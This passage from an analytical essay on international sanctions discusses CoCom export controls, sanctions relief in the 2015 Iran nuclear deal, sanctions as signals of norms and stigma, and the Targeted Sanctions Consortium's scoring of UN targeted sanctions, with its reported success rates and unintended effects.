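Angola was at war, so the effects of sanctions and of fighting are hard to separate. The longest attempt to constrain a major power involved no open war between the two sides. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It eventually had seventeen members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They were not bound by a treaty, but their representatives met in Paris and agreed by consensus on lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses.

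The basic embargo, like today's American export controls on China, came with no demand. Moscow could not get an advanced machine tool taken off the list by releasing a prisoner or withdrawing from a country.

The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, distinguishes several strategies that governments pursued through controls on trade with the East:

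| Strategy | Trade affected | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic embargo | Goods that contribute directly to military strength | Weaken or delay the target's forces |
| Economic warfare | Any trade that would significantly help the economy | Weaken the economy that supports those forces |
| Linkage | Trade that the sender can offer or withdraw | Influence the target's conduct |

A strategic embargo and economic warfare both constrain the target, but judging their effects requires different evidence. One would judge a strategic embargo by its effect on Soviet submarines and missiles, and economic warfare by its effect on the growth of the whole Soviet economy. Mastanduno's economic warfare is a peacetime policy, unlike the wartime economic warfare that Broadberry and Harrison contrast with sanctions.

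In CoCom's first years, the United States favored economic warfare, while its European allies wanted a narrower embargo because they depended more on trade with the East. In 1954, after the Korean War, the members shortened the lists considerably, and CoCom became mainly a strategic embargo. They kept arguing over what to list because the same computer could keep a factory's accounts and help design a missile.

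The Soviet Union was much better placed than UNITA to make what it could not buy, because it had a large arms industry and many engineers. In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc began developing computers modeled on the IBM System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964, and it started producing them in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union also stole technology on a large scale. In the early 1980s a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about this effort.

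Some Western firms broke export controls. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for ship propellers, and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg supplied the control equipment. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. They had reason to be alarmed, but the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, so the damage from the sale is disputed.

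CoCom could at best hope to delay the Soviet bloc's technological progress. The bloc stayed years behind the West in computing and microelectronics, which is the result a strategic embargo should produce. But it would probably have been behind anyway, because Soviet factories had little incentive to innovate, so it is difficult to say how many of those years the embargo added. The persistence of Soviet foreign policy is not evidence that the embargo failed, because the basic embargo was not meant to change that policy.

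Washington did sometimes use the controls for linkage. In 1978, after the Soviet Union put dissidents on trial, President Jimmy Carter refused to let an American company sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States stopped agreeing to case-by-case exceptions to the CoCom lists for the Soviet Union, and kept that policy until 1989, the year the troops left. The lists still limited what the Soviet military could buy, but access to some listed goods now depended on Soviet conduct.

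### Offering to lift a constraint

A sender that offers to lift a constraint in return for a concession seems to be constraining and coercing at once, which is a problem for the definition.

The Security Council made UNITA such an offer before its diamond ban began. Under the resolution it adopted on June 12, 1998, the new sanctions would take effect on June 25 unless UNITA had fully cooperated, according to the United Nations' *Council to Impose Measures Against UNITA, Effective 25 June, Unless It Cooperates* (1998). UNITA did not cooperate, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1176 (1998)* (1998) moved the date to July 1, again unless UNITA complied in full. This attempt at coercion failed, but once in force, the ban could still constrain UNITA by reducing what it earned from each diamond.

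The senders could offer Iran relief from sanctions that were already constraining it. In December 2006 the Council banned the supply of goods and technology that Iran could use to enrich uranium. The United States and the European Union later added much broader sanctions on Iran's oil sales and banks. Peez treats the 2015 nuclear agreement as a successful use of sanctions relief in bargaining, though he also credits the senders' willingness to negotiate in good faith.

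In that agreement, the negotiators treated the two kinds of sanctions differently. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and to give up most of its enriched uranium. In return, it got relief from the main oil and banking sanctions, but sales of nuclear-related goods still needed the Council's approval under an arrangement meant to last ten years. The senders therefore gave up most of the pressure on Iran's economy but kept a check on the goods that mattered most for a bomb. Where they relaxed the old ban, inspections and limits on centrifuges partly replaced it.

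A sender can therefore offer to lift a constraint in exchange for a concession, and the constraint keeps limiting the target until it is lifted. But these two uses conflict, because the more effective the constraint is, the more the sender loses by lifting it, even though the target should also be willing to concede more to end it. A target that sees this may doubt that the sender will ever lift the sanction, which raises s in the condition for a concession and makes holding out more attractive. The trade makes most sense when the concession itself removes the danger, as the dismantling of centrifuges partly did.

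### Whether constraint is a name for failed coercion

A skeptic could argue that governments claim constraint as an aim after coercion has failed. A government imposes sanctions and demands that an army withdraw. When the army stays, the government says it had wanted to weaken the army all along. Since almost any sanction weakens its target somewhat, the government can almost always make this claim, and almost no sanction would count as a failure.

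The record on UNITA lends some support to the idea that constraint is a fallback when coercion fails. According to the UN Security Council's panel, the Council imposed the first sanctions in 1993 to compel UNITA to accept a ceasefire and the election results. In 1999, after UNITA had repeatedly broken its agreements, Fowler's committee made restricting UNITA's capacity for war its first aim and encouraging it to comply its second.

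The usual reply is that an analyst should infer the purpose from the resolution and the design of the measures, whatever officials say later. Giumelli defines a sanction's purpose by how it influences its target. On this view, the 1993 sanctions were meant to constrain from the start, because they withheld the arms and fuel an army needs to fight. If the Council had only wanted to put pressure on Savimbi's circle, it could have begun by restricting their travel and freezing their bank accounts, which it did not do for another four or five years.

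The wording of the resolutions gives this reply less support. In June 1998 the Council condemned UNITA, demanded its cooperation and made the new sanctions conditional on its refusal, which suggests signaling and coercion. But the same resolution also banned the supply of mining equipment and vehicles to UNITA's territory, which makes little sense unless the Council wanted to limit what UNITA could earn and move. Coercion and constraint were probably both aims throughout, and their order of importance changed in 1999.

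The reply answers the charge in this case, but it leaves an analyst much room for interpretation. A ban on useful goods nearly always both hurts the target and weakens it, and an analyst who already knows that the target never gave in will be tempted to stress the weakening. It would be safer to determine the purpose from documents written when the sanctions began, and then to require evidence that the sanctions reduced supplies, raised costs or forced a change of plan.

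The TSC scores constraint separately from coercion, and a sanction can do badly on both. The sanctions on UNITA mostly did so up to the end of 1998. They had not persuaded Savimbi to keep to the peace agreement, and the panel found that UNITA could still buy what it needed for its war and sell diamonds to pay for it.

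## Signaling as a message about a norm

A sender can use sanctions to signal a norm even when they neither persuade the target nor weaken it. When the Security Council sanctioned UNITA in 1993, it also told other governments that a party that loses an election may not go back to war, and that UNITA had broken this rule.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium judges a signal by how clearly the Security Council states the norm and how much stigma the target suffers. Its codebook lists ten norms, including the authority of the Council itself and the norms against nuclear proliferation, terrorism and coups. The Council can state a norm precisely without hurting the violator's standing, or turn a leader into an outcast while leaving people unsure which act was the offense.

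Drafting often makes the signal less clear. United Nations University notes that Council members sometimes settle on compromise wording with a "calculated ambiguity," and that they keep adding demands. A government may then struggle to tell which breach the Council considers most serious.

### The audiences

The TSC's coders chose among twelve possible audiences for a signal, from a leader's relatives to the whole world. Most of them fall into four groups:

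| Audience | What the sender wants it to conclude | Evidence that the message got through |
|---|---|---|
| The target and its circle | Its conduct breaks a norm that others take seriously | It loses contacts and standing |
| Possible imitators | A similar breach would bring similar penalties | They drop or avoid such plans |
| Allies and regional organizations | The sender supports their efforts | They work with the sender instead of acting alone |
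| The public at home | The government has responded | Critics accept the response |

Regional organizations such as the African Union and ECOWAS are often already involved in a conflict and want to know whether the rest of the world backs them. Biersteker and van Bergeijk add that the EU's sanctions on Iran were partly a signal to allies not to resort to military force. That message was more about the EU's seriousness than about a norm, so it fits Giumelli's broad definition of signaling better than the TSC's narrow one.

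A sanction can succeed with one audience and fail with another. The flight ban on Libya let Britain and the United States show the families of the Lockerbie victims that they were still pursuing the suspects, but African leaders came to see it as unfair. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity resolved to stop observing the ban unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. Most of these leaders presumably agreed that states should not bomb airliners, but they objected to the British and American refusal to compromise over the court.

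In the TSC's first results, signaling was more often ineffective when the main audience was the sender's own public or a rebel group. Erickson (2019) mentions in *Punishing the violators* that Germany imposed a few brief arms embargoes on Turkey in the 1990s because of domestic pressure over human rights. Such short embargoes may satisfy critics at home, but the target may also learn to wait them out.

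### Shame and stigma

Biersteker (2015), in *UN Targeted Sanctions as Signals*, treats stigma as part of imposing sanctions and shame as only a possible result, because a target feels shame only if it accepts the norm it is said to have broken. Others can still treat the target as an outcast, whatever it thinks of itself.

The listed financiers of terrorism felt no shame, but their neighbors shunned them. Some neighbors may have disapproved, while others may only have feared trouble with the authorities. Stigma that came from fear was just as real, but it is weaker evidence that anyone had accepted the norm.

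*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen 2014) applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on stigma to states. Other states label a state that violates a norm, attach a stereotype to the label, separate "them" from "us," and finally lower the violator's status or discriminate against it. A label alone is not enough to stigmatize a state. For example, a corruption index labels the countries at the bottom but need not make them outcasts.

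Adler-Nissen describes three ways in which states respond:

- A state can recognize the stigma and try to change, as West Germany did after the Second World War.
- It can accept the norm but deny having broken it. Austria did this in 2000, when the other fourteen EU governments cut back diplomatic contacts because the far-right Freedom Party had joined its government.
- It can treat the stigma as a badge of honor, as Cuba has done under the American embargo. If this works, the sender comes to look like the offender. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly called for an end to the embargo since 1992.

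A target is more likely to recognize the stigma if it shares the norm and respects the sender's moral authority. Powerful states can resist the stigma more easily. In March 2014, after the first Western sanctions over Crimea, the lower house of Russia's parliament passed a resolution inviting the United States and the EU to sanction every deputy who had voted for it.

Hofer (2019), in *The Efficacy of Targeted Sanctions in Enforcing Compliance with International Law*, adds that stigma depends on agreement among the states in whose name the sender acts. Those that consider the sanctions illegitimate may side with the target and help it evade them. A sender that punishes one violator and ignores another also invites suspicion that the norm is a pretext. Erickson's data give some grounds for that suspicion, since sanctions are rare compared with violations and senders tend to spare valued partners.

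Stigma can also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Moiseienko's *How UN Counter-Terrorism Sanctions Are Made* reviews a book by Gavin Sullivan, a human rights lawyer who worked with several Tunisian men in France after they were put on a sanctions list. Sullivan thought people were facing severe consequences on "little or no grounds at all." If he was right, their neighbors learned from the listing whom to avoid but little about what conduct the norm forbids.

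### Why cost makes a signal credible

Any government can say that it cares about a norm, even if it does not. Suppose one government values upholding a norm at 50 and another values it at 5. If both impose sanctions that cost their own economies 2, an observer cannot tell which government values the norm more. Only the first would be willing to pay 20, so imposing a sanction that expensive shows that a government does care about the norm.

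*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders sink costs when they incur them at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them if they later back down, such as making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

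Sanctions can involve both sunk costs and tied hands. Contracts that the sender's companies have already lost are a sunk cost, and a president who vows to keep an embargo until an invading army leaves has tied his hands. But much of the cost is trade that the sender will go on losing. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls fixed costs that a sender will pay in the future "installment costs." If the sender can stop paying these costs, as it can by lifting an embargo, they are convincing only if observers expect it to keep paying.

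Quek tested experimentally how four kinds of cost affect a signal's credibility. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high. The fourth kind, which the sender has already incurred but can offset by carrying out its threat, helped even when it was small. An experiment cannot show how expensive an embargo has to be, but the results suggest that a token sanction may add nothing to a verbal condemnation.

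A token sanction may make the sender look weaker. If a government could have banned oil imports but instead bars six officials from visiting, observers may conclude that it does not care enough to accept a larger economic loss. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) found that military force became more likely after sanctions, especially when the sender was a democracy. They argue that democratic leaders commit themselves in public but face pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own economies little, so the target may underestimate their resolve. Another possible explanation is that governments impose sanctions in disputes already heading toward violence.

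Costlier signals are not always more effective. Post's *Strength in Signals* found that shows of force in military crises brought more compliance when they tied the sender's hands, but not when they only added to its sunk costs.

All this work concerns the sender's resolve. Cost probably matters less when the aim is to isolate a target, because isolation depends on how many others take part. The TSC found that effective signals tended to come with unanimous votes, few reservations from the Council's permanent members and the prompt naming of individuals, none of which costs the senders much. These are only correlations, and a coder who sees a unanimous vote may be more likely to conclude that the target is isolated.

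### Deterring others

A sender that has given up on changing the target's mind may still hope to deter other governments that are considering breaching the same norm. *International Sanctions as Communal Penalties* describes the logic as "breach major international norms and collectively imposed costs will follow." Deterrence, like coercion, relies on the fear of costs, but the sender aims it at governments that are not yet under sanctions.

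Let G be what an onlooker would gain from a breach, C the cost of sanctions, and r the chance it sees that they would follow. It holds back if

rC > G.

Suppose sanctions would cost a violator 100 and onlookers put the chance of being sanctioned at 10 percent. Only those who would gain less than 10 from breaking the norm are deterred. If the sender then punishes one violator and onlookers raise their estimate to 40 percent, those who would gain between 10 and 40 are deterred too. This can happen even if the punished violator never gives in. But if the sender spares its friends, the estimated chance of sanctions stays low for them.

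Erickson cites the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who found that the threat of American sanctions reduced violations of nonproliferation norms. Countries that depended heavily on the United States had good reason not to start a weapons program. Washington therefore imposed sanctions mostly on governments that were harder to influence, and the failures of those sanctions were much easier to see than the programs that never began. Drezner makes the same point about threats in general.

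### Whether a signal can fail

The TSC's data seem to support Jones and Portela's objection that every sanction sends a signal, because all 56 episodes in its first dataset signaled at least one norm. But the TSC's scale requires more than sending the signal:

| Score | The norm | The target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not stated | No stigma, or a clear gain in legitimacy |
| 2 | Stated poorly, for example as one of too many | Little stigma, and perhaps some gain in legitimacy |
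| 3 | Stated | Some stigma |
| 4 | Stated | Strong stigma |
| 5 | Stated clearly | Full stigma or isolation |

A signal counts as effective only if it scores 4 or 5 and UN sanctions at least reinforced other causes of the result. It therefore counts as a failure if the norm is vague or the target gains legitimacy. The codebook separately records whether a listing won sympathy for the listed person, which might encourage others to follow that person's example. In the first analysis, a quarter of the episodes were ineffective as signals.

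A weaker form of the objection still holds. The Council writes its own resolutions, so it largely controls one of the two things the TSC scores. Stigma is also harder to verify than the handover of a suspect, and it may come more from the offense than from the sanctions. Al-Qaeda would have been an outcast after September 11, 2001, even without a UN list. The scale also does not measure whether the signal deterred anyone else.

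A single score can also hide differences between audiences. The TSC gives the sanctions on UNITA from 1999 to 2002 a 5 for signaling because they thoroughly isolated Savimbi and the experts' report publicly named the movement's supporters. The score is more accurate for Savimbi than for those supporters. The report named President Eyadéma of Togo in March 2000, but that July African leaders met in his capital and he became chairman of the Organization of African Unity. He was clearly not an outcast among his peers, although the UN monitors found UNITA's old allies more hesitant after the publicity.

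### What lifting sanctions signals

Audiences draw different lessons from the end of sanctions depending on why they think the sender lifted them. The reason was plain in Angola, where UNITA dismantled its armed wing in August 2002 and the Security Council lifted the sanctions in December. If a sender lifts sanctions while the breach continues, others may conclude that a violator only has to wait. The fourteen EU governments ended their measures against Austria after seven months, although the Freedom Party was still in office. A panel they requested had warned that the measures were stirring up nationalist feeling. Austria's government could present the end of the measures as proof that it had done nothing wrong.

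Suspending sanctions sends a more limited signal than lifting them. The Council suspended its sanctions on Libya in 1999 and lifted them only in 2003, so it could acknowledge the handover of the suspects without declaring that Libya had put everything right. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out that sanctions that failed as a threat can still create a new baseline against which relief looks like a reward.

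Deterrence and coercion can conflict. Keeping sanctions in force after the target complies shows others that a breach has serious consequences, but a target that expects this has less reason to comply. Stigma can cause the same problem even when the sender lifts sanctions as promised. Adler-Nissen notes that a violator's identity may remain "spoiled" after its behavior has changed. The Council can end an asset freeze with one decision, but it cannot make banks and neighbors trust the owner again. A target that expects to remain an outcast has less to gain by giving in.

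## How the Targeted Sanctions Consortium measured success and what it found

Before 2009 nobody had systematically studied how well UN targeted sanctions work. The large datasets grouped them with comprehensive embargoes and with sanctions imposed by single governments. They also measured success by the target's concessions, which reveal little about constraint or signaling.

Thomas Biersteker of the Graduate Institute in Geneva and Sue Eckert of Brown University founded the TSC that year to fill the gap. They had worked together on sanctions since the late 1990s, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013). Eckert had been a US assistant secretary of commerce, responsible for regulating goods with both civilian and military uses.

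The governments of Canada, Switzerland and Britain paid for the research. Sixteen teams on four continents used the same template to study the UN's main sanctions regimes. A regime is the whole series of sanctions the Council imposes over one conflict or threat. Members included foreign ministry officials, former UN investigators and academics such as Giumelli, Wallensteen and Clara Portela, who later criticized the practice of counting signals as successes.

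The officials knew how governments draft and enforce sanctions, but some of them were judging a policy they had worked on. The three governments that funded the project also impose sanctions, so the TSC had some incentive to find that sanctions achieve something. This may have influenced the scores, but the TSC still found that most attempts fell short.

The first dataset left out Iraq, Lebanon, Rwanda, and Eritrea and Ethiopia, partly because money was short and fieldwork was difficult. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (2018) introduces the final version, which covers all the targeted sanctions the Council imposed from 1991 to 2013. The TSC divided these 23 regimes into 63 episodes.

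### Why the TSC counted episodes

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium graded each episode of sanctions separately, because a single grade would have meant little in a case like Somalia. The UN first imposed sanctions on Somalia in January 1992, and they were still in force twenty years later, by which time the Council had different purposes and different targets.

A new episode begins when the Council changes the type, target or purpose of sanctions, or enforces them very differently, usually through a new resolution. For example, the fourth Angolan episode began in January 1999, when the Council started to enforce its existing sanctions on UNITA much more seriously. The TSC excluded periods of comprehensive sanctions, such as the later embargo on Haiti.

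Episodes vary greatly in length. One in Liberia lasted from May to December 2003, while the last one in Rwanda lasted more than twelve years. Each episode counts once, so when the TSC writes that sanctions are effective "22% of the time," it means 22 percent of attempts, not 22 percent of the months in which sanctions were in force.

The coders then decided which aims the Council had in each episode. They treated coercion as an aim if the resolution made specific demands. For constraint, they also looked at the design of the measures, such as which people and goods the Council had targeted. They counted every episode as an attempt to signal.

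*UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) reports that the Council's main purpose was to coerce in nearly 60 percent of cases. Giumelli had found that coercion was the purpose in only three of 22 EU cases. The UN may try to coerce more often than the EU, but the gap may also reflect the two studies' different rules for identifying a purpose.

### An outcome and a contribution

The coders gave each aim two scores. The first describes the outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5. The levels for coercion and constraint in the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook are roughly these:

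| Score | Coercion | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target ignores the resolution or refuses to change | The target experiences no noticeable constraint |
| 2 | It enters talks that could settle the dispute, or it stalls and tries to change the terms of debate | Its costs rise, but it can manage them, perhaps because evasion is easy |
| 3 | It makes significant concessions | Its costs rise slightly, or it delays the forbidden activity or does it less often |
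| 4 | It meets most of the demands or comes close to their core purpose | Its costs rise, it makes minor changes of strategy, or it may be having difficulties |
| 5 | It meets all the main demands | Its costs rise significantly, it changes strategy, or it is clearly having difficulties |

The second score, from 0 to 5, is for what UN sanctions contributed to that outcome:

- 0: the sanctions strengthened the target or increased the forbidden activity.
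- 1: they made no discernible contribution.
- 2: other measures seem to have mattered most.
- 3: the sanctions reinforced other measures.
- 4: they seem to have been necessary but not sufficient, or the target acknowledged their effect.
- 5: they were the most important single factor.

An episode is effective for a given aim if the outcome is 4 or 5 and the contribution is at least 3. It is mixed if the outcome is 3 and the contribution is at least 3. Everything else is ineffective. If a rebel group meets every demand after an army drives it out of its last base, and UN sanctions played only a minor part, the outcome for coercion is a 5 but the contribution is a 2, so the episode counts as ineffective.

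The TSC's standard is easier to meet than Pape's because it counts sanctions as successful even if they only helped produce the outcome. Pape's test would leave very few successes to study.

The TSC considers the sanctions' contribution to an outcome the hardest part to judge, and Liberia in 2003 illustrates the difficulty. In May the Council added a ban on timber exports to its existing sanctions on the government of Charles Taylor, who was arming rebels in neighboring countries. Taylor went into exile in August. The TSC gave the episode a 5 for constraint and a 4 for contribution, partly because Taylor had complained that "something as simple as a toothpick cannot be exported from Liberia."

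The complaint is some evidence that the ban hurt. But a defeated leader also has reason to blame foreigners, and Taylor had other problems. Rebels had come within ten kilometers of the capital in March, and a war crimes court had indicted him in June. The TSC acknowledged such factors, but the rule allows a 4 if the target admits that sanctions had an effect, even when they may not have been necessary. The 2012 report warns that databases like this one represent "thousands of semi-subjective judgments."

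### The Taliban, 1999–2000

In the late 1990s the Taliban controlled most of Afghanistan and sheltered Osama bin Laden, whom the United States had indicted for the 1998 bombings of its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. On October 15, 1999, the Security Council demanded that the Taliban hand him over and stop sheltering and training terrorists, and gave them a month to comply. When they refused, a freeze on their funds and a ban on international flights by their aircraft came into force. The episode lasted until December 19, 2000, when the Council added an arms embargo and other measures.

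The sanctions failed to coerce the Taliban, who kept bin Laden in Afghanistan. This suggests an outcome score of 1. The Taliban proposed alternatives, such as letting Islamic scholars consider the case, and a coder could treat that as an attempt to change the terms of debate and score it 2. Either score makes the episode ineffective, so the coder doesn't need to assess what the sanctions contributed.

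Constraint is harder to judge. The flight ban stopped the international flights of Ariana, the Afghan national airline, making it harder to move people and goods. But the training camps stayed open, and trucks could still bring in supplies from Pakistan. The Taliban could also buy weapons without breaking UN sanctions, and in September 2000 they captured Taloqan, the headquarters of their main opponents. This looks like a burden the Taliban could manage, which scores a 2. A coder who thought the flight ban had slowed terrorist training might give a 3. With a 3, the result would be mixed, provided the sanctions had at least reinforced other pressure, such as the sanctions the United States imposed on the Taliban in July 1999.

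The signal was stronger. The Council voted unanimously and clearly condemned the sheltering of terrorists, though in the same resolution it also deplored opium production, discrimination against women and the murder of Iranian diplomats. The Taliban suffered some stigma, but the only three states that had recognized their government before the sanctions, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, continued to do so throughout the episode. This suggests a score of 3, for some stigma, and a mixed result.

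The TSC's coders may have scored the episode differently, but Biersteker's totals support two of these three judgments. The TSC rated only one attempt at coercion over terrorism effective, evidently the episode covering Libya's handover of the Lockerbie suspects and what followed. It also rated only one of about nine counterterrorism episodes effective as a signal, apparently the one against al-Qaeda that began in September 2001, which Biersteker singles out for praise. The totals don't settle the judgment about constraint, because the TSC rated two-thirds of the attempts to constrain terrorism effective, and the Taliban episode could be among them.

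### The success rates

The TSC published preliminary rates in 2012, and Biersteker reported lower ones in 2015:

| Aim | Effective in 2012 (56 episodes) | Effective in 2015 (63 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 13% (6 episodes) | 10% (5 episodes) |
| Constraint | 42% (22 episodes) | 27% (16 episodes) |
| Signaling | 43% (24 episodes) | 27% (17 episodes) |
| All aims together | 31% | 22% |

In both versions, sanctions constrained and signaled more often than they coerced, though the gap narrowed from about thirty percentage points to seventeen. The gap may reflect what sanctions can do or how the TSC built its scales.

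The overall success rates for 2012 and 2015 are not quite comparable. In 2012 the TSC divided its 52 successes by 168, counting three aims for each of 56 episodes, although the Council had not pursued all three every time. The separate rates for each aim imply about 156 actual attempts, which would make the overall rate 33 percent. In 2015 Biersteker counted only actual attempts. Counting the 2012 attempts the same way, the overall rate fell by about eleven points. Biersteker also cautions that averaging the three aims makes sanctions look more effective than they are, because coercing a target is harder than signaling.

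One possible reason for the fall is that the TSC added episodes that went badly. Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert (2016) call UN sanctions "a moving target" in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the project's book. Over the project's five years, they had to add five new regimes and eleven new episodes in existing ones.

But the number of successes fell for every aim, which new failures alone cannot explain. If the TSC had kept all its old scores and every added attempt had failed, constraint would have been effective in 22 of about 59 attempts, or 37 percent, and signaling in 24 of 63, or 38 percent. The actual rate for both was 27 percent. At least ten percentage points of each drop must come from changes to the original data. Either the coders lowered some scores, or they redefined some episodes.

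The threshold for success did not change, so the coders probably reconsidered individual cases. The TSC had described its first scores as initial and subject to review. The totals do not show which cases changed or why, but at least six of the original 22 constraint successes and seven of the 24 signaling successes were no longer counted as successes. These changes indicate how much the rates depend on judgment, and the later rates are the better guide.

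The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of threat. After September 2001 the Council made no specific demands on al-Qaeda's leaders and tried mainly to constrain the group. Biersteker reports that al-Qaeda virtually lost the ability to move money across borders through banks and other formal institutions. In conflicts over unconstitutional changes of government, two-thirds of the signals were effective, but there were only about six such episodes.

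None of the seven episodes over nuclear proliferation, all in Iran and North Korea, was effective at coercing, constraining or signaling. The failure to constrain is surprising because the Council had banned the supply of goods both countries needed for their nuclear programs. By 2013 North Korea had tested three nuclear devices and Iran had many more centrifuges than in 2006. Both programs might have grown faster without sanctions, and the data end before Iran agreed to limit its program in 2015. Still, in this dataset, sanctions that withheld weapons technology from a determined government were less effective at constraining it than targeted sanctions were in general.

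### What went with success

Biersteker describes four of the five coercion successes in the later data, and the fifth is evidently Libya. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Côte d'Ivoire, sanctions helped ensure that elections went ahead as the parties had agreed. In Sierra Leone, rebels let UN peacekeepers into their territory. Eritrea stopped sending arms to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia.

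In each case the Council wanted something specific that didn't require the targets to give up power at once, although they could lose it in an election. Côte d'Ivoire's president, Laurent Gbagbo, let the 2010 election take place but refused to leave office after losing it. Further sanctions then cut off his access to accounts at the central bank. According to Biersteker, this was decisive in constraining Gbagbo's government before opposing forces overthrew it with French military help.

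The TSC compared effective episodes with the average for all episodes in its 2012 report. The features it found more often in successful coercion and constraint overlap a good deal:

| Feature | More common when coercion was effective | More common when constraint was effective |
|---|---|---|
| Demands and targets | Narrow demands; targets named at once, including key supporters of the regime | A particular government, group or set of supporters, instead of all sides in a war |
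| Sanctions | Commodity bans, especially on diamonds | Bans on diamonds, timber, oil or flights; financial restrictions |
| UN oversight | Guidelines and clear authority to enforce | Expert panels, reports from member states, clear authority to enforce |
| Enforcement | Good evidence of it, with a role for peacekeepers | Clear evidence of it |
| Other instruments | Peacekeepers, international courts, earlier regional sanctions | Military force, disarmament programs, international courts, earlier regional sanctions |

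Arms embargoes did badly on their own, as Cortright and colleagues had also found. They did better when the Council combined them with measures against individuals or commodities. Sanctions on third countries that help a target were rare but seemed highly effective. In Sierra Leone's civil war, for example, the Council sanctioned neighboring Liberia for supporting the rebels. Traffic in illegal diamonds between the two countries almost stopped, which probably contributed to the rebels' decision to sign a ceasefire in November 2000. British troops and peace negotiators also played important parts.

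The TSC emphasizes that these patterns are only correlations, and the data give good reason for caution. The comparison for coercion rests on six episodes, so rescoring one could move a percentage by about seventeen points. *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert 2016) later compared outcomes with every relevant variable among the database's nearly 300. With so few successes and so many variables, some variables will match the outcomes by chance.

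Several of the features also appeared together in the same few wars. The Council banned diamonds mainly in West African conflicts and Angola, and the West African conflicts also tended to have peacekeepers and earlier sanctions from ECOWAS. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the diamond ban from that of the peacekeepers. Across the dataset, diplomacy accompanied UN sanctions in 97 percent of episodes, peacekeepers in 59 percent and military force in 55 percent.

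The link between expert panels and effective constraint could partly reflect better information. Much of what we know about UNITA's fuel shortages comes from the panel that interviewed its defectors. Without that panel, the shortages might have gone unrecorded and the coders might have given a lower score. Panels can also improve enforcement, as the Angola panel did by naming UNITA's suppliers, so both explanations are probably true.

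The TSC also generally found less evidence of evasion in episodes where sanctions were ineffective at constraining the target. This may be because targets evade only the sanctions that hurt them, or because nobody looks for evasion when a sanction is barely enforced. Either way, frequent reports of smuggling do not show that an embargo has failed.

The correlation is not the only reason to favor narrow demands, since both sides can tell when the target has met one. There is also a practical reason to favor enforcement, since an embargo cannot reduce supplies if nobody stops the shipments.

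### Unintended effects

The Security Council turned to targeted sanctions to spare civilians, but these have side effects too. Biersteker reports that the TSC found at least one unintended effect in 91 percent of episodes. Corruption and crime increased in 69 percent, authoritarian rule grew stronger in 54 percent, and governments diverted resources, for example from health care to the military, in 44 percent. Sanctions had harmful humanitarian consequences in 39 percent and damaged the Council's legitimacy in the same share.

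Sanctions can increase crime because banning a valuable good creates profits for smugglers, whose networks may outlast the ban. Sanctions can also strengthen authoritarian rule because the government decides who bears the hardship, as it did in Iraq. In Haiti the Council moved from targeted to comprehensive sanctions, and the regime became much more repressive. The TSC suggests that the regime's leaders had concluded they had little left to lose.

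Some unintended effects were beneficial. The effort to keep rebels from selling diamonds helped produce the Kimberley Process, an international scheme for certifying where rough diamonds come from. Sanctions against al-Qaeda and the Taliban led to better rules against money laundering.

The 2012 comparison suggests that effective sanctions tend to do more harm. For example, authoritarian rule strengthened more often in episodes where coercion or constraint worked. This is plausible because a sanction that hardly affects its target is unlikely to affect anyone else much. But sanctions did not necessarily cause all the harm. The codebook tells coders to record humanitarian consequences only when they are directly linked to sanctions, but its definition of stronger authoritarian rule mentions only greater repression or fewer civil liberties. A government fighting a civil war may well become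 more repressive without any sanctions.

The TSC recorded only whether each effect occurred, not how serious it was. Its 39 percent figure for humanitarian harm could therefore include both a delayed shipment of medicine and a widespread shortage of food. That makes it a poor basis for comparing the human cost of targeted sanctions with that of the embargo on Iraq.

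## Whether constraint is really easier than coercion

In the later TSC figures, UN sanctions constrained their targets in 27 percent of attempts and coerced them in 10 percent. This difference suggests, but does not establish, that limiting what a target can do is easier than changing its mind.

It is reasonable to expect constraint to be easier than coercion because it depends less on the target's own decisions, as Alves dos Reis (2023) argues in the doctoral thesis *Essays on Multilateral Sanctions and Conflict Resolution*. Coercing a rebel leader into a ceasefire requires the leader's agreement, but a bank can freeze the leader's account without it. Complying may even mean that an armed group ceases to exist.

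The success rates support this conclusion less than they seem to, mainly because the TSC sets a higher bar for coercion than for constraint.

### What counts as success

A 4 for coercion means that the target met most of the Security Council's demands or came close to fulfilling their core purpose, while a 4 for constraint can mean only that the target faced higher costs and made minor changes to its strategy. Even a 5 for constraint does not require the forbidden activity to stop.

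If sanctions push a rebel army to sign a ceasefire and release its prisoners, but it refuses to disarm as the Council demanded, a coder would probably call this a significant concession and score it 3, which makes the episode mixed. If sanctions make another rebel army pay more for ammunition and switch from attacking towns to ambushing convoys, that would probably earn at least a 4 for constraint. The second episode would then count as effective, even though most people living nearby would prefer the ceasefire.

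In 2012 the Targeted Sanctions Consortium published the share of mixed results as well as effective ones, which makes it possible to move the bar and recount. In every row below, sanctions at least reinforced other measures:

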